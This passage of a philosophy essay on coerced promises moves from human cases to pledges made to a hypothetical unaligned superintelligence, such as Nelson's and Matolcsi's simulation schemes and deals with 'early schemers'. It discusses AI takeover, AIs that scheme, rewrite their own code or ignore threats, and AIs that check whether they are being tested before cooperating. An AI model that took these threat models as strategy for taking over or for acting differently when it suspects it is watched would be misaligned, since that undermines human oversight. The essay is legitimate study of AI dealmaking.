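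He makes one exception. A bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, and nobody can stop him. If she asks the bystander to smash the teapot, her consent is valid because she sincerely wants him to do it in the circumstances. The case would be different if the bully merely ordered her to ask a stranger to pinch her, and did not care whether the stranger did. She would then have no wish for the stranger to agree, and he would wrong her by pinching her.

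### Whether the argument carries over to promises

Dougherty's reasoning applies naturally to both consent and promises, even though consent releases someone from a duty and a promise creates one. If the mugger complains that his money has not arrived, his victim can answer that he wronged her by the way he got the promise.

The exception for sincere requests also helps with the case of a captive who promises to repay a friend for putting up the ransom. She wants the friend to pay, so her promise should bind, even though a kidnapper's threat led her to make it. When Arnold forces Bill to promise to help Charlie move house, Bill has no such wish. On Dougherty's approach, Bill would therefore not be bound, as Chwang thought, even though Charlie is innocent.

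The conclusion about Angry is harder to apply to other cases. If he warned his victim that he would smash her glasses unless she promised him $100, she seems to owe him nothing. But the buyer who promised an extra $20,000 to a workshop whose costs had risen has a similar complaint, since she has a right to the machine at the old price. If her promise is also invalid, she will not get the machine.

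A promise helps the person who makes it only if the other party trusts it until the time comes to perform. Consent seldom raises this problem. Angry, for example, acts on his victim's consent at once, so she saves her glasses and can still complain about the pinch. The need for trust is a reason to let some promises bind where consent would be invalid, at least when the person giving the warning did not create the danger to profit from it.

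Philosophers also agree more about extorted consent than about extorted promises. Bajaj and Tomlin (2024), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, write that everyone accepts that a coercer may not act on the consent he extorts. There is no such agreement about promises, since Saprai defends Hobbes.

Heir (2025) argues in *Promises and Consent* that a promise to do something that requires consent at the time, such as having sex, is conditional on that consent. If a captive offered sex in return for her release and later refused, her promise would therefore not authorise it, even if Shiffrin is right that promises the victim initiates have force.

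Dougherty's argument does not affect Shiffrin's main claim. The argument is about whether the other person gains a permission or, when applied to promises, a right, and Shiffrin already denies that the coercer gains a right. Whether the victim still has a reason to perform is a separate question. It hardly arises for consent, because someone who consents to a pinch does not have to do anything afterwards.

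### "Spare me and I will send you money"

In Chwang's example, the mugger dictates his victim's promise, so on Shiffrin's view she does not have to keep it. Suppose instead that he demands only cash. She has none, he raises the gun, and she says, unprompted, "Spare me and I will send you money." He lowers the gun and gives her an address.

Dougherty's first condition, read literally, does not fit this case, because the mugger had not thought of a promise and so had attached no penalty to refusing one. But the victim's complaint is that he was about to shoot her, and that complaint does not depend on who proposed the promise. White's account supports the same conclusion. The mugger had made it her job to stop him from killing her, which included thinking of terms he would accept, and it would be strange if he gained a right to her money because she did that job well.

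Whether the victim has a reason to pay depends first on whether she really initiated the promise. She proposed it, but the mugger came for money, and she changed little except the date of payment. The shop-owner, by contrast, responded to a demand for cash by offering a job. Still, the mugger had demanded something impossible, and the victim found an arrangement that let them both walk away. Shiffrin seems to have this kind of case in mind. If so, the victim has some reason to send the money.

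That reason looks weak here. The mugger is leaving the country for good, so there is little chance of rebuilding any relationship with him, and he may take the payment as proof that mugging works. Shiffrin would object that her case does not rest on such predictions, and that the victim should treat him as someone who can still deserve to have a promise kept. But the victim could do that without paying. She has his address, and a letter explaining why she will not send the money would also treat him as a person who can understand a reason.

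The victim's intention when she makes the offer may also matter. Pufendorf would have let her invent any story that thwarted the mugger. Shiffrin is much stricter. She allows someone to mislead a murderer at the door about where his target is hiding, because telling him the truth would mean helping with the crime. But as Simpson explains, she does not allow an elaborate fiction to win the murderer's trust. A victim who offers money she does not intend to send seems to come close to what Shiffrin forbids. Few people would blame the victim, and Simpson's criticism is most persuasive here. If she meant the offer, she has more reason to take it seriously the next morning, though the mugger still has no right to complain if she keeps the money.

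## Pledges to a possibly hostile superintelligence, 2007 to 2024

Since 2007 a few people have publicly made promises to an AI that nobody had built, much as a mugging victim might offer to send the mugger money. They fear that an unaligned AI may one day take over the world and kill everyone, and they want to give it a reason to spare humanity. After a takeover they would have nothing to bargain with, so they promise to reward it in a different possible future, where humanity builds an aligned AI and survives.

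### Nelson's promise to a rogue AI

Rolf Nelson described the first of these simulation pledges in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about future technology. He asked readers to imagine two versions of 2040. In one, people build a friendly AI and all is well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out a calculation to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the Earth into computing machinery, which will kill everyone as a side effect.

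Nelson promised that if the friendly AI came first, he would later ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have arisen. The copy would have the goals, beliefs and observations that the original would have had, so it could not tell that it was a copy. If the copy started to destroy humanity, Nelson would switch it off before it finished its calculation. If it spared humanity and found a harmless way to do the calculation, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read this promise on the internet could not rule out that it was the copy.

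The philosopher Adam Elga had published a similar thought experiment in 2004, with a human villain in place of the AI. Dr. Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender because he might be the duplicate, though Elga was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Nelson (2007), in *Adam Elga on deterrence*, guessed that Elga himself would not give in.

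In an earlier draft, Nelson assigned scores to the AI's options. Suppose a rogue AI that is not a copy scores 1 if it takes over the world and disposes of its makers, and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves them reasonably free. If it is a copy, it scores 0.999 for leaving them free and 0 otherwise. It should leave them free if it thinks the chance that it is a copy is greater than one in a thousand.

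Nelson added a second-order promise. He would ask the friendly AI which of the promises he could have made in 2007 would have done most to turn a rogue AI friendly, and would then act as though he had made that one. In November 2007 he limited what this could require. The chosen promise could use no more than about one hundred-thousandth of humanity's resources and could not require anyone to do anything he considered blatantly unethical. It also had to do some good, for instance by lowering the chance of humanity's destruction from 50 per cent to less than 49.9995 per cent. If no promise met these conditions, he would owe nothing.

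Promising something unspecified is odd, though signing a blank cheque with an upper limit is similar. The larger problem is that the AI might not believe any of this. In *Message to Any Future AI*, a paper written for AIs to read, Turchin (2021) points out that a rogue AI may doubt that Nelson will ever have a friendly AI to ask, or that a friendly AI could simulate it. Nelson admitted that such an argument would not change his own behaviour or his readers', but he thought an AI might reason differently.

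### Matolcsi's ten planets

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi makes a more generous pledge. He imagines that humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, spreads through much of the universe, and then runs many simulations of societies on the verge of building a powerful AI. The simulations are convincing enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over the world.

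When an unaligned AI takes over in a simulation, the people running the simulation watch what the AI does. To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave humans alone. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, because an AI that already knew it was in the real world would have no reason to cooperate. If it later discovers that its world is real, the humans there are still safe, because it has already changed its code.

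An AI that meets these conditions gets ten planets in the real universe, where it may do more or less what it likes as long as it does not torture anyone. Matolcsi would reduce the reward if it killed people while taking over, but would still give it two planets if it left some humans permanently alive and free. An AI that refuses gets no planets, and the humans stop what it is doing and perhaps let it keep running on a server. Matolcsi rules out torture, mainly on moral grounds, and wants every AI that humans create in this way to end up glad it exists.

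The AI would have to trust the humans much as Hobbes's captor trusts his prisoner, because it would give up its power to harm them before they gave it what they had promised.

### How sure the AI has to be

Suppose the AI cares only about how many planets it controls. Let p be its own estimate of the probability that it is in a simulation, and let q be the probability that the humans running the simulation will keep the pledge. If it spares Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real, and gains ten if its world is a simulation and the humans pay. On average it gains 10pq planets and loses 1 − p, so sparing Earth pays when

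10pq > 1 − p.

If p is 0.2, the AI gives up 0.8 of a planet on average and gains 2q, so q must be greater than 0.4.

| p, the chance that it is in a simulation | q must be greater than |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Impossible, even if payment is certain |
| 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.011 |

Whether the pledge binds anyone therefore affects whether it works. An AI that expects the survivors to dismiss the pledge as extorted will assign q a low value and may decide to keep the planet it has. Nelson (2012), in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, called this problem a "credibility gap". People might no longer want to keep their promise once they were safe, or might keep a vague promise in whatever way was most convenient. His own second-order promise could be evaded in this way, since nobody knows in advance what it requires.

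Broken pledges would probably lower p as well. Survivors who had lost interest would more likely run no simulations at all than build elaborate ones and refuse to reward the AIs inside them. An AI that foresaw this would be more confident that its world was real.

Running more simulations can make up for some of this doubt. Suppose the AI thinks humans had one chance in ten of building an aligned AI. It must then be more than 90 per cent sure that humans who succeeded would keep the pledge if they would run one simulation, but only just over 0.9 per cent sure if they would run a hundred. Matolcsi therefore leaves the number open, so that the survivors can choose one large enough to persuade an AI that had doubted humanity's chances. The calculation assumes that the AI gives equal weight to each copy of itself that might exist, and Matolcsi admits that it is unclear how to count copies in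 an infinite universe. With a hundred simulations, the survivors would also owe a thousand planets instead of ten, which makes the pledge more tempting to break. No number of simulations would persuade an AI that was certain all survivors would consider the pledge void.

The AI might also lose much more than one planet by sparing Earth. It could probably expand into space faster if it turned the whole Earth into factories. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.4, the reward must be more than ten times the loss, so the survivors would have to offer over thirty galaxies for a one-year delay. Matolcsi would give an AI significantly more than it expected to lose, and thinks enough people would contribute to make this possible.

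Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose earlier essay Matolcsi was answering, thought humanity's chance of success might be far too small. If survival had required as much luck as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, about one chance in 40 billion trillion, the survivors could hardly secure a single star for the losers by giving up everything they had. Matolcsi replied that the relevant figure is the chance of success among civilisations broadly like ours, including ones whose histories diverged from ours long ago, and he did not believe it was anywhere near that low.

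One reader of Matolcsi's post suggested that the AI could fight back after taking over by simulating many young AIs and letting them do as they pleased. A young AI would then have less reason to think that humans were testing it. Matolcsi answered that the rewards take far more resources than the simulations, and that some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth, while an AI that only counts planets would not. This is a good reply if the AI adds up what it stands to gain, but it helps less if the AI is so unsure who might be simulating it, and why, that it ignores all possible simulators.

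### When a pledge threatens the AI

Nelson's promise to switch off any copy that tried to destroy humanity was also a threat, and he called it one. If the AI gave in, it would be the coerced party, since it would have agreed to spare humanity for fear of what humans might do to it.

Matolcsi denies that his own version threatens the AI: "I don't see how that would count as a threat." He expects most AIs to be pleased that humans had created the simulations. He seems to be right about an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, a standard example of an unaligned AI. If it refuses the pledge, it gets a universe of paperclips in the futures where it wins and none in the futures where humans win, just as it would if nobody had made the pledge. Refusing leaves it no worse off, so the pledge is an offer.

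This is harder to say about the terms he suggests for an AI that mainly wants to survive. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI aligned with humanity. If it only left the humans alone, he would toss a coin to decide whether to switch it off. If it harmed them unnecessarily, its chance of survival would be at most 25 per cent. He left even this AI some chance so that it would gain from having existed, partly to keep the terms from counting as a threat.

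Whether they do depends on the baseline. A small chance of survival leaves the copy better off than never being created, but parents can still threaten a child to whom they gave life. Once the copy exists, a 75 per cent risk of losing its life is worse than being left alone. On a moral baseline, the answer depends on whether humans may switch off an AI for what it did in the simulation. If they may, they resemble Owens's judges, who threaten offenders with a fair punishment. But the copy may have hurt nobody, since Matolcsi would prefer to fill the simulations with unconscious figures or with actors from outside.

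In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Soares described another kind of AI that the scheme would threaten. Suppose an AI cares about how well its copies fare on average. In a universe without simulations, it takes over and does very well. If humans add many copies that refuse the deal and get only a server each, the average falls, so this AI would rather nobody had made the pledge. Soares thought a sane AI would ignore such a threat.

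Ignoring threats can be a sensible policy, and governments that refuse to bargain with hostage-takers hope it is. Critics of Nelson's scheme have argued that a rogue AI could go further and, before looking at the outside world, change its own code so that it would never understand or respond to a threat. Any faithful copy of the AI would have the same change. Nelson seems to have the advantage of speaking first, since he made his promise decades before the AI could read it, but he loses this advantage if the AI changes its code before it reads anything.

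Deafness can hurt the AI if the humans carry out the threat anyway. In Nelson's example, a deaf AI scores 1 if its world is real and 0 if it is a copy, while one that listens scores 0.999 in either case. It should therefore deafen itself only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that its world is real. But the humans would gain nothing by creating a deaf copy just to switch it off. If the AI expects them to realise this and not create one, it loses nothing by being deaf. So the threat works against such an AI only if the humans would carry it out even when they knew it was useless, and people who had just survived the arrival of superintelligence might have other priorities.

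Nelson's 2012 list includes an AI whose policy is to ignore "coercion" or to retaliate against it. Retaliation would be worse, because the pledge could then provoke the harm it was meant to prevent. An AI that ignored only threats could still accept Matolcsi's ten planets, which is a good reason to prefer rewards. In 2007, Nelson had also worried about an AI with a fixed goal of never letting anyone manipulate it through punishments or rewards, and neither kind of pledge would influence that AI.

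### A promise that nobody demanded

The people making these pledges are afraid, but a coerced promise also requires a threat. Matolcsi told a reader that he feared the AI would kill everyone he knew and loved, and that giving up a small fraction of the universe to prevent this seemed an obviously good deal. No AI had demanded anything from him or from Nelson, because the AI they feared did not exist.

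Chwang's losing army was coerced into raising the white flag even though nobody spoke a threat. But Nelson's rogue AI differs from that army's enemy. It wants the matter the Earth is made of, and it kills people because they are in the way, not to get anything from them. It has not made their survival conditional on a promise, so it has not threatened them in the sense that the mugger threatens his victim.

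That could change once AIs knew that humans would reward them for sparing humanity. An AI might then make itself dangerous to get the reward, much as Paley feared that trust in promises to highwaymen would encourage robbery. Matolcsi saw this problem, so if a capable AI in a simulation deliberately chose not to scheme and let humans correct its goals, he would reward it at least as much as one that took over the world and then handed power to an aligned successor.

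People who say that an unaligned AI may kill everyone are giving a warning, and a promise made because of a warning is normally not coerced. Dougherty's example of a man who smashes glasses is a harder case, because the man can invalidate a woman's consent without saying anything to her. But he punishes people for refusing him, whereas the rogue AI would kill people who had never refused it anything.

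Of the categories used for human promises, Shiffrin's initiated promise best fits Matolcsi's pledge. He chose the reward, the conditions and the deductions himself. He had more freedom than the shop-owner who offered the racketeer's son a job, since she was responding to a demand for money. Nelson's second-order promise fits the category less well. He agreed to do whatever would have worked best on the rogue AI, so that AI's goals would largely determine the terms, within his limits on cost and ethics. But the AI never tried to influence the terms, so it would be an exaggeration to say that it dictated them, even indirectly.

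The pledgers also fear a different AI from the one they would reward. If the AI they fear defeats humanity, nobody will be left to give it ten planets. The planets would go to an AI inside a simulation, which has threatened nobody outside the simulation and faces its choice only because the survivors put it there. Turchin's promise is much more like the mugging victim's, because he offers to pay back "the price of my atoms" to an AI that had him in its power and did not kill him.

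The closest ordinary case may be a sailor who vows in a storm to give money to a church if he lives. He is terrified, but he chose the sum himself, no one demanded it, and the church did not cause the storm. The comparison fails in one respect, because an AI, unlike a storm, might read the vow and decide to spare the person who made it.

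## Whether the survivors would owe the reward, as argued up to 2026

Suppose humanity survives, builds an aligned AI and, long afterwards, runs the simulations Matolcsi described. An AI in one of them takes over its world, rewrites its own code and leaves the people there alone. The survivors have to decide whether to give it ten planets.

Hobbes, Locke and Hume wrote about robbers and conquerors, and the modern writers on coerced promises did not have simulation pledges in mind either, so any answer attributed to them is an inference from their theories. The published arguments about the pledges themselves come mostly from online discussions and deal more with whether the survivors would give the reward than with whether they should.

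### The prize for a race

Like Hobbes's captor, the simulated AI has already done its part. But the captor let his prisoner live, while the AI has given the survivors nothing. They were never in its power, and they are alive because their own AI was aligned. In *De Cive*, Hobbes required the promiser to have received some benefit, and it is hard to name one here. The pledge may have made everyone a little safer in 2024, when nobody knew which kind of AI would come first, but this AI did nothing to provide that benefit.

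A better argument comes from *Leviathan*. Hobbes held that a bare promise to give something later, for nothing in return, does not oblige anyone, but he made an exception for a man who offers a prize to whoever finishes first in a race. Although the prize is a gift promised for the future, the winner gains a right to it. If the man had not wanted people to take him at his word, Hobbes wrote, "he should not have let them run". The survivors likewise let the AI act on their pledge. They built the simulation, knew that the AI could read the pledge, and watched it give up what it took to be a real planet. On this reading, they owe the reward even though they gained nothing from the AI's choice.

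Hobbes also thought that people cannot make covenants with animals, because animals cannot understand or accept them, but an AI that reads the pledge and acts on it can do both.

Locke held that a robber's victim need not keep his promise because the robber had wronged him. The simulated AI has not wronged any of the survivors who would give it the reward. They cannot fairly blame it for what a similar AI might have done to them, just as Locke held that the victor in a just war gains no power over the children of the men who fought him. The AI may have wronged people inside the simulation, if they were conscious and it killed some of them while taking over. But that injury to others would hardly justify the survivors in keeping the planets for themselves.

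Locke held that a man's promises bind him but cannot bind his children. Matolcsi offered his own resources and hoped that a few people who had lived through the arrival of superintelligence could cover the cost. If all of them die before the simulations run, Locke would presumably say that their descendants owe nothing, unless the descendants adopt the pledge by running the simulations.

### A promise confirmed in safety

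A court applying the law of duress would first look for an improper threat, and nobody had threatened the people who made the pledge. If the court nevertheless treated the AIs they feared as third parties whose threat produced the promise, an American rule protects promisees who had no reason to know of such a threat. That rule would probably not help the simulated AI, because the pledgers wrote openly about their fear.

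Ratification would still make it hard for the survivors to escape the pledge. No AI can earn the reward until the survivors run a simulation, which they would do in safety, perhaps a million years after the danger has passed. If they created an AI, let it act on the pledge and only then called the pledge extorted, their case would be far weaker than that of the buyers in *North Ocean*, who lost because they complained too late.

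The same timing removes most of the excuses that modern philosophers allow a mugger's victim. Chwang argues that promises imposed by someone else do not bind, but the survivors chose to set the test. Owens's injury account does not excuse them either, because the AI did not wrong them to obtain the promise. Shiffrin argues that a racketeer has no standing to demand that a promise be kept because he is a coercer, but the simulated AI has coerced nobody outside its world.

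It is less clear whether the survivors would owe the reward on Gilbert's account. A joint commitment requires each party to express willingness openly to the other, and the AI cannot tell whether anyone is watching. The commitment might begin only when the humans reveal themselves and congratulate the AI. If so, survivors who quietly switched off the simulation before that point might have broken no agreement, though they would have behaved badly.

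An AI could not take its complaint to court today. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, a set of model rules for AI companies, notes that no law stops people from defrauding AI systems.

Survivors who want to keep their planets could more easily do so by never running the simulations. Until they run them, the promise has no promisee, so nobody has relied on it and nobody can complain or release them from it. Pufendorf would add that they cannot owe it to themselves. On Gilbert's account, they might owe it to one another if they had pledged together, but then they could also agree together to drop the plan. They are therefore least bound when deciding whether to run the simulations, and the rest of the scheme depends on their doing so.

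### Creatures that cannot resist

Hume's theory is less favourable to the AI. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were so weak that they could never resist or make people feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require people to treat them gently, but that people would owe them no justice in the strict sense, which for him included keeping promises.

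A simulated AI is in the same position as those creatures, because the survivors can switch it off, erase its memory or never tell it that they exist. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of an online companion to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It*, makes a similar point about a superintelligence in the real world. Humans could not punish it for breaking its word, so it would have no practical reason to keep a promise. In the simulation, it is the AI that could not punish the humans. The companion also argues that an AI probably won't value keeping promises for its own sake. Many humans do, and the simulated AI would have to rely on that.

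Hume could still find a public interest in giving the reward if the survivors expected to bargain with other AIs. Researchers have already begun to propose such bargains. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes an interview in which the philosopher Will MacAskill suggests that an unaligned AI might prefer a deal with humans to attempting a takeover. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over but could help people stop more dangerous ones. An AI that doubts humans will keep their side of a deal would need better terms to make up for the risk.

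These deals pass Hobbes's test of benefit more easily than Matolcsi's pledge does, because the AI helps people in its own world. *A very simple model of AI dealmaking* considers an AI that wants tungsten cubes and must choose in 2026 whether to comply with humans or defy them. If humans control the world in 2099 and judge that it complied, its chance of getting cubes is t × p_H, where t is the chance that they honour the deal and p_H is the chance that they succeed in making the cubes if they do. If humans are in control but judge that it defied them, it gets nothing.

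For example, suppose that defiance gives the AI a 10 per cent chance of taking over and compliance gives it none. Suppose also that compliance has a 90 per cent chance of leading to a world where humans are in control and judge the AI compliant, and that whoever is in control can certainly make the cubes. Defying is then worth 0.1 to the AI and complying is worth 0.9t, so it should comply only if t is above about 0.11. If nobody ever honours such deals, t is zero and complying gains the AI nothing.

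A survivor who cheats one simulated AI may therefore lower t for every later AI that finds out. How much this matters depends on whether the survivors still need AIs they cannot control. They may not if they already have an aligned superintelligence.

The public also has an interest in people not feeling too indebted to machines. In the comments on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, one commenter worried about prominent researchers coming to believe they had obligations to a non-human entity. Another, Knight Lee, agreed, and wanted such promises to affect mainly what people do in the far future, after they have won, and not decisions that could determine whether they win. Matolcsi's pledge meets this condition, since he would give the reward only after humanity had survived.

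### Creating and deceiving the promisee

Besides making a promise to this AI, the survivors created it with goals that made the reward attractive and put it in a false world to see what it would do.

In December 2025 a writer who posts as Kaarel published *Honorable AI*, which proposes a different bargain with an AI. A reader commented that AIs owe humans their existence and so would be glad that humans had created them and offered them a deal. An AI might well be glad, but that would not release humans from a promise to it, just as parents who promise a child a bicycle still have to buy it even though they gave the child life. Matolcsi thinks that because humans created the AI, the survivors would have obligations to it even if it refused the deal.

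Matolcsi published the plan and hopes that AIs will read it, which makes it less clear that the plan deceives them. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden considers tests that mislead an AI about its situation. He suggests telling AIs that some of what they have seen is false, without saying which parts, and would then no longer call the tests deceptive. By that standard, an AI that has read the pledge and knows its world may be a simulation has been fairly warned, much like a shop assistant who knows that some customers are inspectors.

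This defence does not cover one of Matolcsi's suggestions, that the simulators could interfere with an AI's thinking so that it underestimated humanity's chance of building an aligned AI. An unaligned AI in the real world that reached the same low estimate would then be unable to trust its own calculation. Matolcsi was unsure whether this interference was ethical, and thought the scheme could work without it.

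He was right to hesitate, because an AI that the simulators had misled in this way might refuse the deal because of the false estimate and lose ten planets. The simulators would have offered it a bargain and then damaged its ability to judge whether to accept, so it would have a reasonable claim to the reward even though it never met the conditions.

Pressuring or deceiving the AI would not excuse the survivors from giving it the reward. Only the victim can cancel a contract made under duress. So even if the survivors' terms amounted to a threat against the AI, it could still insist on its planets.

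Finnveden mainly worries that AI companies will make their own real promises unbelievable. Researchers constantly test AIs in invented situations, so an AI that receives a genuine offer has good reason to suspect another test. He therefore wants companies not to deceive AIs about situations in which the companies might later need to make honest deals, and not to fake offers that a well-meaning outsider might make. A company that staged Matolcsi's offer just to see how its AI would respond would break the second rule and make the real pledge harder to believe.

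Forethought turned these ideas into a policy. Researchers would put special tags around statements that an AI could trust, and the company would commit to never lying inside the tags, with narrow exceptions for some training data and safety tests. The company should also never make a deceptive offer of cooperation to an AI that did not know about the policy, except in some safety tests. Survivors who followed such a policy could run the simulations only if they meant to give the reward.

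### What the AI lost by trusting the pledge

Even if the pledge itself does not bind the survivors, they might owe the AI something because it relied on them. Similarly, Chwang thought that Charlie's reliance might give Bill a reason to help him move house.

The simulated AI has lost very little. The planet it gave up did not exist outside the simulation, and if nobody had made the pledge, it would have got no planets. It changed its own code, but the survivors could probably restore an earlier copy. Putting the AI back where it would have been might therefore require only a server, which Matolcsi would probably give even to an AI that refused. Only the promise itself can explain why the survivors should hand over ten planets.

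Finnveden's compensation proposal has a similar result. He would have companies promise that an AI will not regret an action it reasonably believed would help humans and harm its own interests. The companies would pay in proportion to both the AI's loss and their own gain. In the simulation both are small, unless one counts the information the survivors got from the test. Forethought would have companies declare a general intention to compensate AIs, especially deceived ones. It asks for a firm commitment only once they have worked out the details, but meanwhile it asks them to keep the AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the prompts so that they could pay later.

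It seems wrong, though, to let the survivors value the AI's sacrifice at nothing. A casino that had secretly given a player a counterfeit chip could not refuse to pay his winnings on the grounds that the chip was worthless. The AI staked what it believed might be a whole planet, and the survivors arranged for it to believe this.

The survivors may have a better excuse if handing over the reward would harm someone. Matolcsi recognised that an AI might want to do something terrible with its ten planets. He would not let it, but would honestly try to find an alternative that it valued as highly. If its great joy were hunting foxes, for example, he might offer it thirty planets with robot foxes that could not feel anything. This is a sensible way to treat a promise that would be wrong to keep as made, although for some AIs there may be no acceptable substitute.

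### Whether they would choose to pay

Soares doubted that the survivors would want to give the reward even if they had the resources. He guessed that "one big universe is more than twice as Fun as two small universes", since two people can enjoy themselves more in one room than alone in separate rooms. People who thought this way would rather keep their planets than use them to save an Earth in another world.

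In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi replied that many people clearly think one Earth is worth a few extra planets, and that they could give these up from their own share. He would not find a future very glorious if it had no such people or did not let them act on their values. He also accused Soares of inconsistency for warning people that AI would kill their children while dismissing a way to make this less likely that would require little sacrifice.

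That reply depends on people keeping the values they had while they were afraid, and Matolcsi was not sure he would. He expected to care less once he and his friends were safe, so he described his commitment as "just my current self yelling at my future self". A reader asked why the future self should listen, since an adult would ignore his childhood vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that the adult probably would spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way if the child had asked for only that much. The reader doubted that this would carry over to the far future. People today value extra money less as they get richer, but people who valued every extra planet equally would feel the loss of even a small share.

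Another reader advised him to promise only to think carefully about the scheme later. Matolcsi feared that, with nothing at stake, he would think carefully and conveniently decide not to pay. He proposed instead to carry out the scheme if he found no serious new drawbacks and the costs and benefits still looked roughly as they had in 2024. That is a reasonable kind of promise because it lets him respond to new facts, but not to no longer being afraid, which he could foresee when he made the promise.

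### Insurance between worlds

Soares and others in the same discussion also treated the pledge as a kind of insurance. Nobody yet knows whether our world will build an aligned AI. If people in every world at risk would give up a little of their wealth should they succeed, AIs that win in the worlds where people fail would have a reason to spare them. People would pay only in the worlds that succeed, which turn out not to have needed the insurance.

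Soares objected that civilisations with good prospects would see humanity as a bad risk, just as people would not share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Another commenter answered that people would want to join the pool at the age of ten, before anyone had started smoking. The commenter argued that if every child had a one in ten chance of growing up to own a galaxy, most would promise a millionth of it in return for good health care if they stayed poor.

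Soares was suspicious of a deal that looks good only to people who have not yet worked out their own chances. He compared it to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. He accepted that the amounts could, in principle, be large enough to matter. If survivors give a millionth of their resources, only one civilisation in a thousand survives, and the AIs demand a thousand times the value of what they give up, the losers still get a trillionth of their universe. But he thought that civilisations as unprepared as ours might nearly all fail for the same reasons, leaving too few to provide the reward, and that the AIs might get better offers elsewhere.

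One commenter compared the survivors' position to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In the usual version, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he asks for the $100. You gain nothing by paying now, although before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays. The survivors would likewise be deciding whether to give the reward after learning the outcome.

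Parfit's stranded driver differs from the survivors because he would have died in the desert if the motorist had not trusted him. Soares said he would pay the motorist for this reason, not because he had committed to paying. When he imagines refusing, he imagines never having got home. A survivor can imagine refusing to pay the simulated AI and still being alive, because his own AI was aligned. To have a reason to pay, he would have to care about people in other worlds, or about what he would have wanted before he knew which world was his.

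The insurance argument also leaves unclear whom the survivors would owe. Suppose villagers agree that anyone whose house survives a fire will help the others rebuild. A man whose house survives owes his neighbours that help because they agreed to do the same for him. The people in different possible worlds have made no such agreement and cannot complain to one another, and the simulated AI is not one of the insured. The argument gives people a good reason to want to be the kind who hand over the reward, but it does not give the AI a right to the planets.

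### Honour and the paperclip maker

In *Honorable AI*, the AI makes the promise and humans have to trust it. Kaarel imagines that people find an AI of roughly human ability that would keep its word even in extreme situations. They offer it half the universe if it promises that, for a thousand years, it will destroy all attempts to build advanced AI and otherwise disturb human life as little as possible. If it accepts, they give it access to the real world and let it become more capable. If it refuses, they will eventually pause its world.

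Kaarel admits that this comes close to telling the AI to promise or die, and that an otherwise honest being might feel free to lie in reply. The reasoning that makes such an AI trustworthy could also be dangerous for a person, who would feel obliged to pay if kidnappers forced him at gunpoint to promise half his future income to a criminal organisation. Kaarel answers that one should consider, before any offer arrives, which policy it would be best to be known for. People with a good policy would accept fair deals and keep them, but reject unfair ones even when accepting would leave them better off at the time, to avoid giving anyone a reason to threaten them.

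This is good advice for someone who has not yet promised, but it is less helpful to a hostage who already has. It is also dangerous for people who never lie, because if they do not intend to pay the kidnappers, they cannot pretend they will and may be shot.

The policy also needs a standard of fairness, and Kaarel's own example shows how hard it can be to apply. The people making the offer are somewhat like Pufendorf's armed guide, who did not send the bandits, because the reckless AI project that threatens to end the simulated world is not theirs. But Kaarel concedes that in one version they would create a copy of the AI just to hear the offer and delete the copy if it refused. They would be responsible for that danger. Kaarel suggests looking for an AI that does not mind having short-lived copies, which would help only if its consent were genuine.

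The survivors could not use this policy to withhold the reward. They set it themselves, nobody threatened them, and the AI accepted their terms. If Kaarel's AI should honour a fair deal with humans, then humans should presumably honour one with an AI.

A commenter called TsviBT thought that even a sincere promise might not survive further reflection. TsviBT brought up the Baby-Eaters, imaginary aliens with a horrifying way of life, and asked why we shouldn't trick them if it would work. The two writers continued the argument in messages they later published, where TsviBT described a case much like the survivors'. You have set aside a solar system for an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. On reflection, you realise you could take it back without losing the rest of the universe, and that all reasonable agents would accept your doing so. Do you still keep the agreement?

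Kaarel did not claim a full answer, but suggested that one could commit the way people commit to a career in the circus or to the family business, by coming to care about the thing itself. The question of whether to back out would then seem out of place. TsviBT found this kind of commitment beautiful but thought it belonged to friendly relationships, not to dealings with hostile strangers.

The paperclip case is harder than the Baby-Eater case because it has no victims. Breaking a promise to the Baby-Eaters might protect their young, but taking back the solar system would only make its owner richer. TsviBT also assumed an answer to the main question by supposing that all reasonable agents would accept the betrayal. Some of those agents might well object if the paperclip maker had already spared a planet in return for its solar system.

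TsviBT once went back on a significant commitment and still thought it right, reasoning that people worth cooperating with would still have been willing to deal with someone who had done so, if they knew enough about it. Survivors who kept the ten planets might pass this test with their friends, most of whom would not care about the paperclips. The survivors would have more trouble passing it with an AI deciding whether to trust a human promise.
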